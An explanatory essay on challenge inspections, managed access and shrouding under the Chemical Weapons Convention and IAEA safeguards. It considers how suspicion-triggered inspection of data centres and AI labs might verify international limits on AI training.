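# Challenge inspections and managed access as models for AI verification triggered by suspicion

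## Routine inspection and inspection on suspicion

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, that one party to an arms control treaty requests because it suspects another party of a violation. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Nuclear agreements provide for a similar measure, the special inspection, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may seek when a state's information is inadequate for verification. The chemical treaty combines challenge inspections with managed access, which is negotiated so that inspectors can settle the allegation while the host protects unrelated secrets.

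People who design limits on advanced AI have begun to borrow these methods. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a US-Chinese agreement in which a jointly governed technical body would "request managed access when evidence suggests noncompliance". No international AI agreement with inspections exists, so all the practical experience comes from other technologies, mostly chemical and nuclear weapons.

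### Declarations and routine inspections

Verification starts with a declaration, a state's or company's formal statement of what it holds or does. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, a state must declare whether it owns chemical weapons, where they are and in what quantities, along with any plant for making them that has existed at any time since 1946. It must also declare the relevant civilian chemicals and facilities every year. The treaty divides the chemicals subject to monitoring into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals are under the strictest regime, with systematic on-site inspection and monitoring instruments, while Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are subject to data monitoring and on-site checks.

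A routine inspection requires no allegation. Inspectors visit a site because the state has declared it, and they compare what they find with the declaration.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states, is responsible for inspections relating to chemicals. All its members sit in its Conference, which elects a smaller Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. According to an OPCW statement in Diplomat Magazine, published when the organisation had 191 members, it carried out 241 routine industry inspections a year, and more than 80 states had industry subject to inspection. As of July 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

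Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that promise. Its inspectors audit a plant's records, measure the nuclear material, take environmental samples, and fit seals and cameras that show tampering. In its overview of safeguards, the IAEA says that routine inspections are the type it uses most, and that it may carry them out only at "strategic points", the places through which it expects nuclear material to flow. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

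### The undeclared site

Routine inspection checks a list of declared plants. An inspector can find that the owner has lied about a plant on the list, but has no reason to visit one that the owner left off.

Until 1991, the IAEA's safeguards system "focused mainly on nuclear material and activities declared by the State", according to an agency booklet. That year it emerged that Iraq had run a clandestine weapons programme while a full safeguards agreement was in force, and trouble in North Korea followed soon after. The agency "was not equipped to detect undeclared nuclear activities", in the words of the American national laboratory PNNL. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, in more than one country, although each weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced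 a bomb. Baker counts no known major failure of the stronger system that replaced it, but a hidden plant that inspectors never found would not appear in any count.

The main repair was the Additional Protocol, a legal supplement that states may add to their basic agreement. It gives inspectors access to every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle and to all buildings on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two. Inspectors can use this access to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the state's reports without anyone having to accuse the state of cheating. It is therefore an option between a scheduled visit and a formal challenge. Baker notes that the agency looks into suspect sites far more often under the Protocol because doing so is much easier politically.

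Even so, the IAEA cannot rule out undeclared nuclear material in many states. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024, it could conclude for 75 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, as it could for 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. The figures for 2025, which the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported in July 2026, are similar, at 75, 63 and 32. Chemical inspectors face the same problem in Syria. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) describes continuing concern over undeclared stockpiles after more than a decade of incomplete or inconsistent disclosures.

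Inspectors therefore tend to learn of hidden sites in some other way. Baker explains that in the nuclear system, national intelligence agencies voluntarily pass tips to the inspectors. These tips come partly from spies and partly from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. The inspectors then need the right to visit the suspected site.

### Why intrusive access stays exceptional

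States, including some with nothing to hide, refuse the obvious remedy of letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the refusal to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn, on the same visit, how to strike it.

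The two political scientists put this into a model with a state B that might arm and a state A that watches. In each period B can pay a cost k for a secret arms programme, which succeeds with probability λ. Success is impossible to hide. If the programme has not yet succeeded, A still detects it with probability τ. When A relies only on its own intelligence, a deal that both will keep exists exactly when

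δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward for compliance. W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, V is what B would get if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward B stands to lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

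Suppose, for illustration, that the secret programme succeeds 5% of the time and that A's own intelligence catches 20% of the attempts that fail. Cheating then has a 24% chance of coming to light. If inspectors raise the catch rate to 80%, that chance rises to 81%, and many more deals look safe to A. But opening up also changes what each side could expect from a war. In the model, it can never improve B's prospects or worsen A's. If the shift is large, A may do better by breaking the deal than by honouring it. Coe and Vaynman find that under some conditions no degree of openness will satisfy both states.

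Their historical cases support this fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear that they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed inferior. The most successful agreement of the period limited the building of capital ships, which each navy could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only arms that each superpower could monitor on its own. In their account, Iraq's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow. Motives like these are hard to establish, especially Iraq's, but the theory does predict which kinds of deals succeeded.

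An older school of scholars held that domestic politics did more to block arms control than worries about espionage did. In an example from Daley that fits this view, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to police a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty of that year did not cover underground tests. Coe and Vaynman would reply that domestic opponents have such power only because the trade-off is usually severe: a government cannot offer its hawks intrusive monitoring of the other side without accepting the same at home. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the trade-off determines how much intrusion a government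 must accept to gain more certainty, and politicians decide whether to accept it.

The burden of inspection also depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how the mix of civilian and military uses affects the chances of cooperation. In Daley's summary of their comparison, missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Better instruments let a monitor see more without entering the building, but they do not necessarily help, because information used to monitor an agreement can also be used to gain a military advantage (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021).

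An agreement can limit what inspections reveal by reserving the most intrusive measures for cases of suspicion. Inspectors routinely see a little everywhere, and the remaining measures form a suspicion tier, which nobody may use without a trigger, meaning the evidence and the decision that together open an inspection. States that arouse no suspicion then keep their secrets. Inspections in the suspicion tier investigate a particular allegation, which gives both sides a basis for arguing about what is relevant. However, detection is weaker in the long periods between triggers, and the threat of inspection deters only a cheat who believes that somebody will carry it out. Inspections also still leak information about the states that others distrust, and Iraq's behaviour suggests that those states have the most to fear from such leaks.

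### What an AI inspector might examine

Most proposals for AI verification focus on training, the process in which a model learns from data, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Agreements could set a threshold for the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Daley's test case is a pact that would require states to declare in advance every run above a fixed amount of computation, and would ban any large run that was not both declared and monitored.

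Six kinds of evidence could matter to an inspector at a data centre or a laboratory.

- Chips are the specialised processors that do the arithmetic, and a count of them gives an upper limit on how much training a site can do.
- Power meters record how much electricity a site draws, from which an inspector can estimate how hard the chips have been working.
- Job logs are the computer system's own records of which programs ran on which chips, when, and for how long.
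- Training code is the software that sets out how a model learns, and it contains many of a laboratory's trade secrets.
- Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model.
- Staff can explain the records, and may know of runs that appear in none of them.

Showing any item on the list could do harm. According to Daley, a monitor checking whether a run had stayed below a threshold could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises "its most valuable industrial process". Even a series of summary reports might reveal the timing of its experiments. Model weights are more sensitive still, because an inspector who left with a copy would have the finished product, whereas a tour of a chemical plant shows an inspector how the plant works.

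Baker is more hopeful about the secrecy problem. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so he thinks it is reasonable to ask states to disclose where their data centres are. To verify what happens inside, he relies on methods that would check the chips without exposing the data or software on them, but these still need development. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run privacy-preserving computations. Daley considers it conjecture that monitoring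 could keep evidence of compliance separate from secrets when the other party is a hostile state. The disagreement matters because the more such hardware can verify, the less often inspectors will need to go inside.

In AI, the equivalent of an undeclared site is a secret cluster of chips. A cheat could also split one large training run among several firms or countries so that no single part crosses the threshold. An inspection on suspicion might uncover either, but it would do little about more efficient training methods, which could let a developer stay within the limit and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

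### Five questions for any inspection on suspicion

Inspection regimes of this kind differ in what evidence triggers an inspection, who decides, how quickly inspectors get access, what the host may hide, and what happens if the host refuses.

On paper, the IAEA needs little evidence to make a special inspection. It may do so if it considers that the information it has from a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for it to do its job. It does not first have to show a violation.

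The IAEA can form that judgment itself, but the OPCW's chemical inspectors cannot. In an October 2025 statement, its director-general reminded the Executive Council that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" and that only member states can act on an allegation.

How much speed matters depends on what a cheat could do during the delay. A chemical plant is hard to move in a day, but a developer can copy a finished model very quickly. Daley warns that a system which detects a banned run only after the model has been copied provides "information, not a warning", so he wants a rapid challenge process.

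The OPCW must verify "in the least intrusive manner possible" consistent with doing the job in good time. This general duty doesn't specify what the host may hide, so the inspector and the host still have to argue over access to each restricted area.

Refusal is the hardest of the five. Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on the consequences of a serious breach, with graduated steps such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. An agreement would also have to settle whether a refusal is itself a breach. Outsiders can easily misread a refusal. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide when it obstructed the inspectors, and that the resulting doubt helped cause the 2003 war.

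## The chemical weapons challenge inspection, hour by hour

Diplomats argued over most of these questions for years while writing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they settled several by setting deadlines in hours. The rules for challenge inspections are in Article IX of the treaty and Part X of its Verification Annex. No state has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the rules have never been used.

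### From "anywhere, any time" to managed access

In April 1984 U.S. Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. He told the delegates that verification had been the great obstacle to a full ban, and that his draft contained "an entirely new concept" for overcoming it. A U.S. Army article written during the talks describes the idea as unimpeded access to any location or facility that a state's government controlled. The slogan that became attached to it, "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal", went further, since a government does not obviously control every private factory on its territory.

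The United States later dropped the demand. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, describes this as one of two American concessions that sped up the negotiations. In July 1991, the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in submitting a new proposal for challenge inspections, according to a timeline by the Federation of American Scientists.

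The United States initially asked for the most access but then did much to limit it, partly to protect its own secrets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) that a host's ability to frustrate inspectors under the final text came largely from competing American interests. An intelligence official told the committee that US negotiators had weighed verification against constitutional rights, sensitive information and commercial secrets. The executive branch said the final regime "largely reflects" what the United States had proposed.

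Other governments were much further apart. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the talks set out their positions. Some delegations wanted to give the host a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144, and one proposal was for six months. On access, positions ranged from almost unrestricted entry to a regime that might, in exceptional cases, allow inspectors only a flight over the site. The chairman's compromise gave the host up to 48 hours normally, and up to 120 when it had unrelated secrets to protect. Some delegations also wanted inspection quotas, but others feared that quotas would turn an exceptional measure into a normal one, and the draft had none.

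### What a request must contain

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may request an inspection of any facility or location on another party's territory, or anywhere else under that party's jurisdiction or control. States should first try to resolve their doubts through talks "whenever possible". A state that receives a query has 10 days to answer it, and the Executive Council can pass on questions or ask for a group of experts to study the matter. But a state that sees no point in talking can request a challenge inspection immediately.

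Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide factory abroad, which the host has never declared, is making nerve agent. According to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, its request must give at least:

- the state it wants inspected, and the state where the site lies if that is a different one;
- the point of entry at which the inspectors will arrive;
- the size and type of the site;
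- the concern itself, including the treaty provisions at issue, the nature and circumstances of the possible breach, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion;
- the name of the observer it would like to send.

The accuser may withhold the site's exact location until the OPCW's Director-General needs it to give the host 12 hours' notice. The accuser should then supply coordinates, to the nearest second of arc if possible (about 30 metres on the ground), and a diagram of the proposed perimeter. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence.

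The accuser can also ask the Director-General beforehand whether a team is available. If none is, the accuser can delay its request to avoid alerting the suspect weeks before inspectors can travel.

The treaty requires states to refrain from "unfounded" requests but does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required items and, if any are missing, helps the accusing state complete it. He cannot reject a request because he finds the case weak.

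### The red-light rule

The accuser sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General acknowledges it within an hour and begins preparing the inspection once the request is complete. Meanwhile, the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection under a red-light rule, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a council votes to stop it.

The Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it because they consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. Weak evidence is not a listed ground, though members could try to describe a thinly supported request as frivolous. The Council's discussions may not delay the inspection team. Since the accused state is entitled to at least 12 hours' notice,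 the Council's deadline falls no later than the inspectors' arrival.

The Council has 41 seats, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. Other matters of substance require two thirds, or 28 votes. Because the threshold counts all members, an abstention or absence helps the state that requested the inspection.

The distribution of seats makes a veto harder still. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form a group with ten seats, and all the other regions together hold 31, exactly the number of votes a veto needs. No single region comes close to that number. An accused Council member cannot vote, so if it comes from outside the Western group, its supporters need at least one vote from that group.

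During the negotiations, one group of delegations wanted the opposite, a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if a council votes to approve it. They proposed a two-thirds majority. On a Council of 41, any 14 members could then have prevented an inspection by abstaining, without having to defend the accused in public. At the other extreme, some delegations thought that only a consensus of the Council should be able to stop a request, and some wanted the Council to have no say at all before an inspection began. The final rule is much closer to what these delegations wanted than to the green-light rule.

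### The timetable

The main clock starts when the team reaches the point of entry. These are the latest times the treaty allows for a site the host has not declared.

| Time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General has told the host which site the team will inspect. |
| Hour 12 | The host has begun to record vehicles leaving the site. |
| Hour 24 | The host has accepted the accuser's perimeter or proposed another. |
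| Hour 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter. |
| Hour 108 | Any dispute over the perimeter is over, and the host has given access. |
| Hour 192 | The inspection is over, if it began at hour 108 and took the full 84 hours. |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team has submitted a preliminary report. |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host has received a draft of the final report. |
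| 30 days after the inspection | The team has submitted the final report. |

Most of the possible delay comes from negotiating the perimeter. If the host objects to the accuser's line around the pesticide factory, it can propose one further out. This alternative must enclose the whole requested area and should normally stay close to it, for instance at a short, uniform distance. The talks at the point of entry must end by hour 24. If they fail, the host has to take the team to its proposed line by hour 36, where the two sides may negotiate for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's line becomes the final perimeter.

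This gains the host only time and some distance, because by hour 108 it must provide access inside the perimeter that the accuser originally drew. While the argument continues, the inspectors can work outside in a strip up to 50 metres wide, where they may set up monitoring instruments and take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water.

Once inside, the team negotiates access to each building or room under managed access. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitutional duties on property and searches. If it shields something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. The inspectors start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

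Declared plants get much less time. The host must deliver the team to the perimeter by hour 24, and at most of these plants the briefing may last no more than three hours, so inspectors could be inside by hour 27. The longest delay therefore applies to undeclared sites, which routine inspectors never visit. Negotiators allowed it because an undeclared site may be a military base or a laboratory with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and nobody there has prepared for foreign visitors. The delay is still awkward for a measure whose main purpose is to reach hidden plants.

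### Watching the exits

To limit the damage from delay, the treaty provides for exit monitoring, which tracks what leaves the site before the inspectors can enter. By hour 12 the host must start collecting information on every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can use traffic logs, photographs or video recordings, or let some of the inspectors do the recording themselves. When the full team arrives at the perimeter, it takes over the monitoring, films the exits and checks the rest of the boundary for other exits under escort. The team may also inspect departing vehicles under managed access. If the host refuses to open a lorry fully, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the lorry is not carrying anything relevant.

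The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives in the country and need not start recording traffic leaving the site until 12 hours after. If it uses all the time allowed, lorries can leave unrecorded for a full day. For up to another 24 hours, until the team reaches the perimeter, the only record of that traffic may be the host's own.

People on foot and private cars may leave without a search at any time. This exemption matters little at a chemical factory, because a production line is too large to remove in a car. It would matter far more at an AI laboratory, where an employee could walk out with a model's weights on a portable drive. An employee could also send the weights over a network, and a log of vehicles would show neither. An AI agreement that copied the chemical timetable would need some way to monitor data leaving the site from the moment the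 host learned of the inspection.

### The inspectors and the observer

The Director-General chooses the team from routine inspectors whom he has specially designated for challenge inspections, and must keep it as small as the task allows. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on it. This ban makes it harder for the accuser to use the inspection for spying, the fear that Coe and Vaynman found behind many failed negotiations. But it also excludes the people who know most about the suspicion.

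The accuser can send an observer, who may be one of its own citizens or come from a third country. The observer travels to the perimeter with the team and may contact the accuser's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspectors tell the observer what they are doing and finding, and the observer can recommend lines of inquiry, but the team decides how far to follow them. The host decides what the observer may see inside the site. The accuser pays for the observer's stay.

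Some delegations wanted a right to send an observer. Others saw that as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and some of them thought it would imply distrust of the OPCW's staff. In the final text the host may refuse the observer, but "as a rule" it should accept, and the team must record any refusal in its final report. The chairman expected most states to use the arrangement and thought it a great chance to build confidence. He may have been too hopeful, because an observer in touch with a hostile government all day is an obvious source of leaks, and a host with real secrets would have reason to prefer a recorded refusal.

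### The report and the penalty for abuse

The team reports its findings and assesses how much access and cooperation it received. The assessment matters because a host can obstruct an inspection without openly refusing it. The host sees the draft first and may ask the OPCW's Secretariat not to share information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat decides, accepting these requests where it can. The Director-General then sends the final report to every member state, while the sensitive details stay in a secured appendix in The Hague.

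The Council reviews the report and considers whether anyone has broken the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. It does not have to pass a formal verdict. Some delegations had asked for one, but the chairman avoided it because he thought others could misuse it in public.

The only penalty that Article IX itself mentions for an abusive request is financial: the Council "shall examine" whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. Heavier sanctions are possible in principle because, according to the U.S. government, the Council's general powers over compliance extend to abuse of the treaty's rights. The Council can ask a state to correct the problem by a deadline and, if the state doesn't, recommend that the Conference suspend some of that state's rights. These include the right to request challenge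 inspections, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out. Still, a government that is confident of its evidence risks little more than paying some of the inspection's cost, and even one that is only searching for evidence might find that acceptable.

A host that refuses to admit the inspectors breaks the treaty, because every party has agreed in advance to permit challenge inspections. The host can lose the same rights as an abusive accuser, and the Conference can recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations. The committee doubted that losing voting or information rights would deter a state that believed it needed chemical weapons. It expected political isolation and economic sanctions to be stronger deterrents, but it could not imagine other governments imposing them unless the United States built support for doing so.

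### What a host could remove in five days

If the host uses all the time allowed, the inspectors get in 120 hours after the notice. How much evidence the host can destroy in those five days depends on what it is hiding.

A stockpile is the easiest thing to move. The Senate committee judged that keeping undeclared chemical weapons was probably the simplest serious violation to commit, because a country that already has them needs only a storage area, which could be small and nondescript. It thought 100 tons or less might be enough for a state that plans to fight its neighbours. During the first day, when nobody has to record vehicles leaving, five lorries carrying 20 tons each could remove that much agent, not counting the weight of containers or shells. The accuser might see the lorries leave by satellite, but the inspectors would find the building empty.

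At a factory, workers can drain tanks and drive away drums in a few hours, but reactors, pipes and ventilation systems take longer to dismantle, and their absence would be hard to explain. Some chemical traces may also survive on surfaces, in drains and in the soil. Washing away the agent may not be enough, because inspectors can also test for its degradation products, the compounds it breaks down into. How long these compounds last depends on the chemical, the surface and the weather, so five days of cleaning might be enough at some plants but not at others.

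A careful cheat could also try to defeat the chemical tests. A study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, led by the former arms control official Kathleen Bailey, suggested that clever chemists could dilute the telltale substances, mask them with others that give a stronger signal, or turn them into something less suspicious during washing. These tricks usually depend on the host knowing which tests the inspectors will run, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was not sure that states could be kept from finding out. Even a positive result might have an innocent explanation, since states may keep up to one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes. This explanation would be weaker at a pesticide factory that the host had never declared.

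American experts disagreed about how much this mattered. The intelligence agencies warned that a host could thwart a challenge inspection of an undeclared site by using the delays and the managed access rules. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then part of the US government, largely shared their pessimism, but thought a host could deny inspectors only definitive evidence, and only by abusing the rules.

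Both sides looked to the United Nations inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War. Karen Jansen, an American officer who had led some of the teams, argued that inspectors do not need complete surprise. Iraq had months to clean up the obvious sites, but the teams still found machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul. She wrote that a trained inspector can tell when something is not quite right. The intelligence agencies drew nearly the opposite lesson. The teams in Iraq had far more freedom than the treaty would give, with no limits on photographs, samples or documents, yet the agencies thought it unlikely that anyone would ever establish how many chemical weapons Iraq had made or stored.

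The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. Jansen's cases show that inspectors can discover that a programme exists, while the agencies were asking whether inspectors can account for all of it. A challenge inspection has the more modest task of settling a specific suspicion about one place. The evidence from Iraq suggests it has a fair chance of doing so at a factory, even after five days' delay, but a poor chance at a warehouse.

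The American government didn't expect any system of challenge inspections to find a "smoking gun", and relied instead on the accused state's duty to demonstrate its compliance and on the inspection team's account of how far that state had cooperated. The committee found it hard to judge whether the OPCW would act on an inspector's sense that something was wrong. It warned against waiting for incontrovertible proof, because many people could die before anyone obtained it. If the host has removed the evidence within its five days, the member states will have to decide how to respond to a report that describes locked doors and freshly washed floors but no nerve agent.

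## Managed access and shrouding at sensitive sites

A host can keep inspectors out of part of a suspected site without necessarily violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the site may hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex cover what the host may hide and what it must do for the inspectors in return.

### What the host owes in return

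The host may not use managed access to conceal a breach, and it must try to address the suspicion in another way for each thing it shields. If the owners of the pesticide factory cover a tank or keep the team out of a storeroom, the host must try to show that that tank or storeroom is not used to make nerve agent. The treaty suggests lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look into a room from its entrance, and it allows other methods.

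Inspectors may use only the methods they need to settle the allegation. They may not record information clearly unrelated to it, or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Within these limits, the two sides negotiate how far inspectors may go into each place, what they may do there, which tasks the host's staff will perform, and what information the host will supply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not clearly settle what happens if the host and the inspection team cannot agree on access to a room. It gives the host a right to take protective measures but leaves the extent of access to negotiation. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed a hypothetical inspection. In their view, a host can use a managed access technique only if the team agrees to it. But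 the host controls physical access, and the experts expected a deadlock over access to be one of the most likely reasons for an inspection to end inconclusively.

### Papers, shrouds, screens and samples

The treaty lists seven protective measures as examples, and a host may propose others.

The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, but inspectors still see the rooms and can ask for other records. The workshop recommended auditing log books, overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices to check whether a plant's activity fits its stated purpose. For example, a factory that buys far more of an ingredient than its pesticides require would have to explain the excess. The host can weaken this check because it decides which papers are sensitive, and could include the invoices.

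Two of the seven measures are forms of shrouding. One applies to displays, stores and equipment in general, and the other to sensitive equipment such as computers and electronic systems. A shroud hides markings, dials and fine detail but leaves an object's size and position visible, which is often all inspectors need. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation at the treaty talks, described in *Inspections on Request* how shrouding worked in British practice inspections. At one nuclear site, every shrouded object was too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty.

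Inspectors cannot tell from the size of a shell or bomb whether it contains explosive or nerve agent. For these weapons, Cooper pointed to instruments that use X-rays, ultrasound or neutrons to examine the filling from outside.

A host may also log off computers and turn off devices that display data. This hides readings such as temperatures and flow rates but leaves the vessels, pipes and filters in view. Chemical inspectors can usually work without these readings because their evidence is mostly physical. At an AI data centre, the same measure would hide much of what inspectors had come to examine.

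Limits on sample analysis hinder chemical inspectors more. Their main instrument separates a mixture into its compounds and identifies each one, so a full reading could expose a company's recipe. The treaty therefore lets the host restrict the analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the three schedules, or of their degradation products. At the time of the workshop, the OPCW used "blinding" software with five levels to do this. At the strictest level, the machine reported only whether a sample contained a Schedule 1 chemical, without naming it. The analyst could not tell whether the match was exact or partial, or whether the machine was working properly.

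The software would also miss a new nerve agent that was not on the schedules. Inspectors who suspected one would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. They would have little room for mistakes, because the OPCW's staff thought a team could realistically collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during an inspection. The workshop's alternative was to run the full analysis with the host's representatives in the room. This would reassure the host that nobody had tampered with the test, but the inspectors would still see the recipe.

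In exceptional cases the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. For example, one inspector might check for prohibited activities in a pilot plant, where a company tests new processes, while the rest of the team waits outside. This limits how many outsiders see the process but still allows first-hand inspection. However, the team must rely on one person's observations and expertise, and a specialist in sampling might miss something that a chemical engineer would notice.

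### Choosing rooms at random

The remaining measure is random selective access, in which inspectors choose a fixed number or share of the buildings on a site, or of the rooms in a building, and stay out of the rest. The host avoids revealing the whole site or building but cannot predict which parts the inspectors will see.

British officials devised the method after their early practice inspections went badly. Inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch", as Cooper put it, and became more suspicious when a building they had struggled to enter turned out to be empty. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts instead let the team pick 20% of the visible bunkers. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited while staff masked the sensitive features. Checks on the staff going in and out ensured that they removed nothing. The inspectors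 never got an overall picture of what the bunkers held.

The hosts at a site that made nuclear weapon components went further. They divided one building into some forty zones, not all of which followed its internal walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them, or about eight, to enter. They subdivided some very sensitive zones and let the inspectors choose again within them. Cooper thought this free choice "to all intents and purposes precluded" the presence of chemical weapons items in any zone.

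The arithmetic alone does not support so strong a claim. If a building has N rooms, k of them hold evidence of a violation, and inspectors enter n rooms without any clue about where to look, their chance of finding at least one of the k is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that 2 rooms out of 40 hold a violation and inspectors choose 10. The chance that the first of the two is among the 30 unopened rooms is 30/40, and the chance that the second is there too is then 29/39. Multiplied together, these give a 56% chance of missing both and a 44% chance of finding at least one.

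| Rooms opened, out of 40 | 1 room holds a violation | 2 rooms do | 5 rooms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 36% | 69% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 78% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 98% |

The method is therefore much better at finding a large programme spread over many rooms than a single hidden laboratory. If two rooms contained evidence of a violation, inspectors would have to open 27 of the 40 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, which would leave the host little it could keep hidden. Subdividing the zones makes small objects even harder to find. If inspectors may enter a fifth of the zones and see only a fifth of each, their chance of seeing one small object is 4%.

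A clean result should also lower an inspector's suspicion only modestly. If an inspector initially thinks it equally likely that two of the 40 rooms hold a violation or that none does, then after finding nothing in 10 rooms, the inspector should still put the chance of a violation at about 36%.

Cooper's conclusion makes more sense as a claim about how hosts behave. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought that a violator would almost certainly refuse entry to a building containing filled chemical munitions, because refusal would do less political damage than discovery. If they were right, few guilty hosts would accept even a 20% risk of discovery, so offering inspectors a free choice of rooms is some evidence of innocence. But the offer is evidence only if the host makes it before knowing which rooms the inspectors want, and cannot empty them or withdraw the offer afterwards. It is also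 weaker evidence when the equipment has an innocent use, since a guilty host may expect to explain the equipment away.

The workshop's imaginary host offered inspectors access to five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. If one room had held a violation, the inspectors would have had a one in three chance of entering it. Some participants thought the team should have refused, because they considered random selection most effective for spaces that look the same from outside and serve the same purpose, such as a row of bunkers. Laboratory rooms may have quite different uses. Several participants wanted the team to walk through the building with the doors open before choosing its five rooms. Any clue the inspectors saw would improve their odds, but they would also see more of what the host wanted to hide.

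### What the British trials tested

In 1990, a British defence minister told Parliament that the country had completed six practice challenge inspections in two years, all at government-owned sites (Hansard, 1990). They were meant to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security, and to draw lessons for the treaty talks. He said Britain had been the first country to do such practical work. Britain then extended the trials to industry. CBW Events' documentary catalogue, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists a February 1991 report on two joint inspections with Germany and a June 1991 paper on practice inspections at civil chemical plants.

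John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. If he was right, a host that closes a building completely has a weak excuse. To prepare for partial access, Cooper advised hosts to work out beforehand the smallest part of a missile, an aircraft or a room that they had to hide. They could start by offering less access, which might be enough, and then allow more until they reached that limit. He also recommended carefully controlling what staff said to inspectors, a precaution he thought people easily overlooked.

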